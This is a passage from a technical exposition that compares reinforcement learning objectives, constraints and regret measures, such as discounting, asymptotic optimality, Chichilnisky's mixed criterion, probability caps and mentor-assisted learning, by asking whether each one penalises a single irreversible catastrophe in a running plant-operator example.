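If there is a trap, the correction can come too late. An operator with γ = 0.99 will accept 1 unit today in exchange for ruin 459 days from now. Over a million days this operator collects 460 units, and the regret is 999,540. A growing horizon doesn't prevent such trades. With the weights e^(−√t)/√t, an operator on day 10,000 accepts 1 unit for ruin more than about 1,090 days away. By the time the horizon is long enough for the operator to regret the trade, the plant is already ruined. The operator has followed an optimal policy throughout, so its residual regret is 0 every day.

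### Asymptotic optimality and traps

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* warns that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. Once the agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore all optimal. For example, an operator who destroys the plant on day 0 counts as asymptotically optimal from day 1, because no later action can do better than any other.

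The criterion also permits infinitely many mistakes, as long as the probability of making one tends to 0. Suppose that on each day t from day 2 onward, if the plant is working, the operator skips maintenance with probability 1/t. In the recoverable version, this causes at most about 13 outages on average in the first million days, and the regret is sublinear. In the ruin version, the plant survives through day n with probability 1/n, so the operator is certain to destroy it eventually, and the expected income over the first million days is about 15. Yet the policy is asymptotically optimal in both versions, because the chance of a mistake within any fixed horizon tends to 0.

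An agent that has to be asymptotically optimal in every environment it considers possible may be forced into a trap. The paper explains that it must explore every trap because the trap might contain "hidden treasure". For example, suppose the plant has a red button that either destroys it or doubles its income forever, and pressing the button is the only way to find out. If the button doubles the income, an agent that never presses it will always fall short of the optimal value, so an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually press it with probability 1. Until then its observations are the same in both environments, so it must also eventually press the button if doing so destroys the plant.

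This holds even if the agent gives the doubling a one-in-a-billion chance. The Thompson sampling agent in the paper draws a hypothesis, follows that hypothesis's optimal policy for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Running the plant normally provides no evidence about the red button, so the agent has the same small chance of drawing the favourable hypothesis each time, and eventually draws it.

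A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected value under its beliefs, would not press such a button. It would therefore not be asymptotically optimal, but in this case that is a weakness of the criterion, not the agent. The paper compares the two kinds of agent on a choice between many actions. One known action always gives 1−ε, one unknown action gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 1,000 candidates for the unknown action, ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent always takes the known action and loses 1 in total. Thompson sampling tries about 500 candidates before it finds the best action, and loses about 500. If each wrong candidate destroyed the plant instead of wasting a step, Thompson sampling would destroy it on the first attempt with probability 0.999.

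The argument for asymptotic optimality is that Bayes-optimal behaviour is only as good as the agent's initial beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of beliefs can make a Bayesian agent behave very badly. If the agent wrongly believes that every alternative is a trap, it may follow a poor policy forever, as long as that policy brings in some reward, and never test the belief. Asymptotic optimality rules out this failure by requiring enough exploration to overcome any initial bias, but in an environment with real traps, that exploration can destroy the plant.

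## Objectives and regret measures that make one catastrophe count

Bias and Blackwell optimality count a single outage, but only when choosing among policies with the same gain. Economists and computer scientists have proposed other objectives, constraints and measures of regret that might give one catastrophe its own weight. The test for each is whether a single disaster lowers the score, whether it does so regardless of when it happens, and how much other reward would make up for it.

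### A weighted sum of the two criteria

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, asks how a society should rank endless streams of well-being with one entry per generation. To show the problem with discounting, she imagines the destruction of the Earth in 200 years. She writes that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, the Earth's output then is worth a few hundred thousand dollars today, so preventing the destruction would justify spending no more than the price of an apartment. Her figure is too low. At that rate, a dollar 200 years away is worth about 1/17,300 of a dollar today, so a yearly output of $30 trillion would be worth about $1.7 billion. Her point still holds, because $1.7 billion is only about half an hour of that output.

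Chichilnisky scales each generation's well-being to lie between 0 and 1 and proposes two axioms for ranking streams of well-being across generations. The first forbids a "dictatorship of the present". Under such a dictatorship, whenever one stream ranks above another, there is some date beyond which changes to either stream's well-being cannot reverse the ranking. The second forbids a "dictatorship of the future", in which changing the well-being of any finite number of generations never affects the ranking. She also requires a criterion to give every stream a number, and a higher number whenever one generation is better off and no other is worse off.

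The long-run average is a dictatorship of the future because changing the rewards on a finite number of days never affects it. Discounting has the opposite problem, a dictatorship of the present, in which early rewards can settle a ranking whatever happens later. Suppose one plant runs for its first 100 days while another is idle. At γ = 0.99, the first plant is then so far ahead that nothing later can change the ranking. Even if the operator destroys it on day 100 and the second plant runs forever after that, the first has the higher discounted value, 63.4 against 36.6.

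A weighted sum of the two criteria satisfies both axioms, although neither criterion does so alone. For a policy whose gain exists, we can write it as

$$W=w\,(1-\gamma)V_\gamma+(1-w)\,g$$

where w lies strictly between 0 and 1. In Chichilnisky's general version, the first part may use any positive weights with a finite total. The second part extends the idea of a limit to streams that never settle down, and gives no weight to any finite set of generations. She proves that every continuous criterion satisfying her requirements has this form, provided that the rate at which it trades one generation's well-being for another's does not depend on how well off they are.

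With equal weights, the operator now prefers the plant that is idle for 100 days and then runs forever, by 0.683 to 0.317. The table gives the loss from a single mistake at γ = 0.99, on a scale where a plant that always runs scores 1:

| Mistake | Discounted value alone | Gain alone | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage on day 0 | 0.634 | 0 | 0.317 |
| Outage on day 500 | 0.0042 | 0 | 0.0021 |
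| Ruin on day 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ruin on day 500 | 0.0066 | 1 | 0.503 |

Ruin passes the test, since it costs at least 1−w on any date. It also has a finite price. A payment of x today adds w(1−γ)x to the mixture, so the operator accepts ruin in the distant future for anything above

$$x=\frac{1-w}{w(1-\gamma)}$$

That is 100 days' income here. With only a tenth of the weight on the discounted part, the price rises to 900 days' income.

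A recoverable disaster gets much less weight, because only the discounted part of the objective counts it, and that weight shrinks the later the disaster comes. The operator would cause an outage on day 500 for less than half a day's income now. The axioms protect the near future and the endless tail, but they don't cover a long, finite disaster a few centuries away.

### Why the mixture may have no best policy

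The idle plant shows a different difficulty. The operator can collect rent of 0.4 a day or start the 100-day repair that restores an income of 1 a day. At γ = 0.99 the discounted part favours the rent, while the gain requires a repair but not on any particular date. If the operator starts the repair on day n, the equal mixture is

$$W=0.7-0.017\,\gamma^n$$

The score is 0.683 for a repair on day 0, 0.694 for day 100 and 0.6999 for day 500. Each extra day of waiting raises it slightly, but it never reaches 0.7, and never repairing scores only 0.4. No policy is optimal, because a later repair date is always better than the one chosen.

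Krass, Filar and Sinha studied this weighted objective for MDPs in *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* (1992). They showed that an optimal policy may not exist, that randomised stationary policies can outperform deterministic ones, and that policies that depend on time can do better still. In the idle plant, for example, a deterministic stationary policy either repairs at once or never does, so it scores at most 0.683. A policy that starts the repair with probability 0.001 each day scores about 0.698, because it almost always collects some rent first and is certain to repair eventually.

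Krass, Filar and Sinha also gave an algorithm for finding a policy within any chosen distance of the best possible value. Such a policy is easy to find for the idle plant, where the operator can collect rent until a fixed late date and then make the repair. But the operator has to keep to that date. An operator who reapplies the same mixture each morning will always find waiting strictly better, never repair the plant, and end up with 0.4.

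The conflict disappears if the discount rate falls towards zero over time. Chichilnisky (1997), in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, considers a society that harvests a renewable resource and values both what it consumes and the stock that remains. She reports that an optimal plan exists under the mixed criterion if and only if the discount rate tends to zero. The plan then approaches the highest level of well-being that the resource can support forever. The idle plant behaves similarly under the weights e^(−√t)/√t. Repairing it around day 3,040 maximises the discounted part and also gives a gain of 1, so the mixture has an optimal policy.

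She cites tentative evidence that people discount in this way, at 15% or more a year for periods up to about five years, 10% for ten years, 5% for thirty to fifty years and 2% for a hundred. But a sufficiently late outage still counts for almost nothing if the weights have a finite total.

### Caps on cost and on probability

A designer can also leave the objective alone and restrict which policies the agent may choose. The usual model is the constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises reward while keeping a separate cost within a limit. In *Avoiding extinction*, Chichilnisky (2009) argues that maximising discounted well-being subject to a long-run survival constraint is equivalent to maximising her criterion, which treats present and future equally.

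In the ruin version of the plant, requiring a gain of at least 0.999 limits the total chance of ruin to 0.001, but in the recoverable version the same requirement does nothing to prevent a single outage. The idle plant still has no optimal policy under this requirement, because the operator must repair it eventually but always prefers to do so later.

Designers often limit the average cost per step. Let $c_k$ be 1 if a disaster occurs on day k and 0 otherwise. The limit is

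$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac1N\,\mathbb E\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}c_k\right]\le d$$

The average cost is the gain of a different reward, so it also ignores a one-time loss. A single disaster has a weight of only 1/N in an average over N steps, which goes to zero as N grows. A policy that causes one therefore satisfies the limit even when d is 0, however large the designer makes the cost.

Whether a limit on average cost prevents ruin depends on how the designer records the cost. If the cost is 1 on the day the operator destroys the plant and 0 afterwards, the long-run average is zero, so even ruin satisfies a limit of zero. If the cost is 1 on every day that the plant lies in ruins, the average equals the probability of ruin, so the limit caps that probability.

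Discounting the costs fixes the problem only for early disasters. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted total, the operator may destroy the plant with certainty on day 459 or any later day.

A cap on the total probability of catastrophe has neither fault. If the chance of catastrophe on day k, given none before, is $p_k$, the cap is

$$1-\prod_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p_k)\le\delta$$

The date doesn't appear, so a risk of 0.001 uses up the same amount of the allowance on day 0 as on day 10 million. The table compares the three limits, with each disaster costing 1 on the day it starts:

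| Policy | Average cost at most 0.001 | Discounted cost at most 0.01, γ = 0.99 | Total probability at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain disaster on day 0 | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| One certain disaster on day 10,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A disaster every 10,000 days, from day 10,000 | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A one-in-a-million chance every day, forever | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
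| A single chance of 0.001 on any one day | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

An agent under this cap can't take a constant daily risk forever, however small the risk. Over 10,000 days, a cap of 0.001 allows a daily risk of about one in 10 million.

The objective doesn't penalize risk below the cap, so an operator with no better use for the allowed risk will accept a 0.001 chance of destroying the plant to gain a single unit of reward. No reward can justify exceeding the cap. The designer must also decide which outcomes count as catastrophes, and the cap doesn't cover a loss that falls just short of the definition.

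The agent must also keep track of the risk it has already taken. Suppose the operator takes a 0.001 risk every day and, each time the plant survives, applies a new cap of 0.001 to the future. Each decision meets that day's cap, but the plant has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 days and is certain to fail eventually.

### Requiring the total risk to vanish

A learning agent doesn't know the probabilities in the cap. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let it ask a mentor instead of testing dangerous actions. At each of T steps, the agent sees an input, such as a description of its situation, and either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do and the agent copies it.

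The payoff $\mu_t$ at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through all T steps, so regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input, $y_t$ is the agent's action and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. The agent never observes the payoffs because in practice people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

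Plaut and colleagues require the expected regret to tend to 0 as the number of steps T grows. Ordinary sublinear regret is a far weaker requirement, because only the average risk per step would have to tend to 0. Suppose the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent runs a risk of 1/√T at every step. The average risk then tends to 0 as T grows, but when T is 10,000, the risk is 1% per step and the agent's chance of surviving every step is about 2×10⁻⁴⁴.

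The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. The paper assumes "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

For example, two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer if they are otherwise alike. The agent doesn't have to know L, but it must be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

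This assumption alone isn't enough. The paper proves that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1, so the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Because there are more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them.

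Each wrong guess carries little risk, but the risks add up. With L = 1, a million steps, 1,000 questions and about 31,600 sections, a wrong guess has an average risk of about 1 in 126,000. The agent guesses wrongly about half a million times, so its chance of survival is about 2%.

The positive result therefore restricts the mentor. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that isn't too rich, as measured by its VC dimension or its Littlestone dimension, two standard measures of how hard a class is to learn. With the VC dimension, the inputs must also come from distributions that are not too concentrated. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input, then, leaving aside constants and logarithms, the regret is at most

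$$T^{-1/(2n+1)}$$

and the number of questions is at most of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and adjusts the weights when it hears from the mentor. It draws a policy according to these weights and takes the action that policy proposes, unless the input is too far from every earlier input where it has seen the mentor take that action. In that case, it asks the mentor. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the risk from each. For n = 1 and a million steps, the bounds are roughly 100 mistakes with a risk of 1 in 10,000 each, or 0.01 in total, and 100,000 questions.

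These rates get much worse as n grows. For n = 10 and a million steps, the same formulas give a regret of about 0.52 and about 720,000 questions. The regret formula reaches 0.01 only after 10⁴² steps.

Within a run, this measure passes the test, because a given risk of catastrophe reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion whether it comes at step 5 or step 500,000. But the guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it provides little assurance if the mentor will probably cause a catastrophe anyway. The run length, T, must also be known in advance, because the algorithm's level of caution depends on it. The total risk is lower for longer planned runs, but it does not fall as a single run goes on.

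### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may still earn very little. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues add ordinary rewards and consider MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They again assume local generalization, this time for the probabilities of moving between states. Kosoy's earlier learner with an adviser also dealt with traps, but only with finitely many states, where an agent can eventually ask about every state.

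The regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start in the same state and each follows its own policy. Plaut and colleagues split it into two parts. State-based regret is the reward the mentor's policy would get in the states the mentor visits, minus the reward it would get in the states the agent visits. Action-based regret is the reward the agent loses in the states it visits by acting differently from the mentor. If the mentor keeps the plant running and the agent destroys it, almost all the regret is state-based.

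They prove that if an algorithm keeps the total irreversible risk within R of the mentor's under every suitable assignment of risks, its regret in reward is at most (T+1)R. Departing from the mentor can lose at most about T in reward, so keeping the risk within R limits the expected loss to about TR. Because the agent never observes the payoffs, they can be chosen afterwards in the proof to represent whichever transitions matter.

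For n = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, R is at most $T^{-1/4}$ and the regret in reward is at most $T^{3/4}$. Over a million days, these bounds are about 0.03 and 31,600. The number of questions is also about 31,600, which is lower than under the 2024 bounds, but the risk is higher.

Of the two guarantees, only the vanishing bound on irreversible risk covers a single catastrophe on any date. The guarantee on reward mainly limits early ruin. Suppose the mentor always maintains the plant. An agent that destroys it in the first half of the million days loses at least 500,000 days' income, so a regret of 31,600 allows this with a probability of at most about 6%. Over a trillion days, the figure is about 0.2%. The probability falls towards zero because the benchmark stays the same when the agent destroys the plant. But ruin 1,000 days before the end loses only 1,000 days' income, which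 is well within the allowed regret. A regret of 31,600 could also come from 316 outages instead of a catastrophe.

Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It relies on a known class of policies, a lot of computation and perfect measurements of the distance between states, and its bounds are barely sublinear when n is large.

### Declining to act when losses have no limit

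A mentor isn't always available, so *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) lets the agent abstain instead. At each step, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The expected reward from committing changes gradually with the input, and committing is worthwhile at one familiar input, the origin. The agent treats inputs as less familiar the further they are from the origin.

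A single careless step can make expected regret infinite. Suppose the reward for committing is 1 minus the input's distance from the origin, and the inputs are so spread out that their average distance is infinite. An agent that always commits on the first step has an infinite expected loss, even though its loss in every run is finite. The accident with fines of 2, 4, 8 and so on had the same effect on the gain.

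Even a cautious agent can have high regret. If every input is at distance T, the agent can't tell whether committing always earns 1 or loses about T. Committing even once risks losing about T, and never committing may forgo 1 on each of T steps. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected regret is about T/2 whether the agent commits or abstains.

The algorithm commits only within a distance of roughly ln T from the origin. It divides this region into small cubes and stops committing in a cube once the evidence shows that the reward there is negative. When the inputs are independent draws from any fixed distribution, the expected regret is sublinear. For n = 1, however, the main term of the regret bound is about $T^{2/3}(\ln T)^2$. With its constants set to 1, this term falls below T only after about 24 million steps, and until then the bound is weaker than the one for an agent that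 always abstains.

If the reward falls by 1 for each unit of distance, the algorithm can lose up to about 14 on a single step in a run of a million steps, and about 21 in a run of a billion. The distance rule keeps any one loss small compared with the length of the run. But the target is sublinear regret, so a loss of a million would be disastrous over a million steps and negligible over a trillion. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that any error stops being catastrophic once T is large enough, and suggest traps as a model of errors that remain catastrophic however large T is.

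### Charging for each failure

Programs that train simulated walking robots often end the attempt when the robot falls, but a long-run average needs a task that continues. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021), Zhang and Ross instead return the robot to a starting position and apply a fixed penalty. Hisaki and Ono, in *RVI-SAC* (2024), adjust the penalty automatically during training to keep the frequency of falls below a chosen level.

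If the robot earns an average of $\bar r$ per step before these charges, falls on a fraction f of steps and pays C for each fall, its gain is

$$g=\bar r-Cf$$

Suppose a robot's careful gait gives a reward of 1 per step and never leads to a fall, while a faster one gives 1.2 and leads to a fall every 1,000 steps. With a penalty of 100 per fall, the faster gait has a gain of 1.1 and the robot should use it. With a penalty of 300, the faster gait's gain is 0.9 and the careful gait is better.

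The cost therefore penalizes only the frequency of falls. If a robot falls once and never again, f is 0 and the cost has no effect on the gain. Adjusting the cost to meet a target frequency amounts to capping the average cost, which doesn't rule out a single fall either. A target of one fall in 1,000 steps allows 1,000 falls in a million steps, and even a target of zero allows any finite number of falls.

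Restarting the simulated robot also turns a fall into a recoverable loss, whereas a real fall that destroys the robot is a trap. For a single fall to count under the gain, the designer has to leave out the restart or make the penalty permanent.
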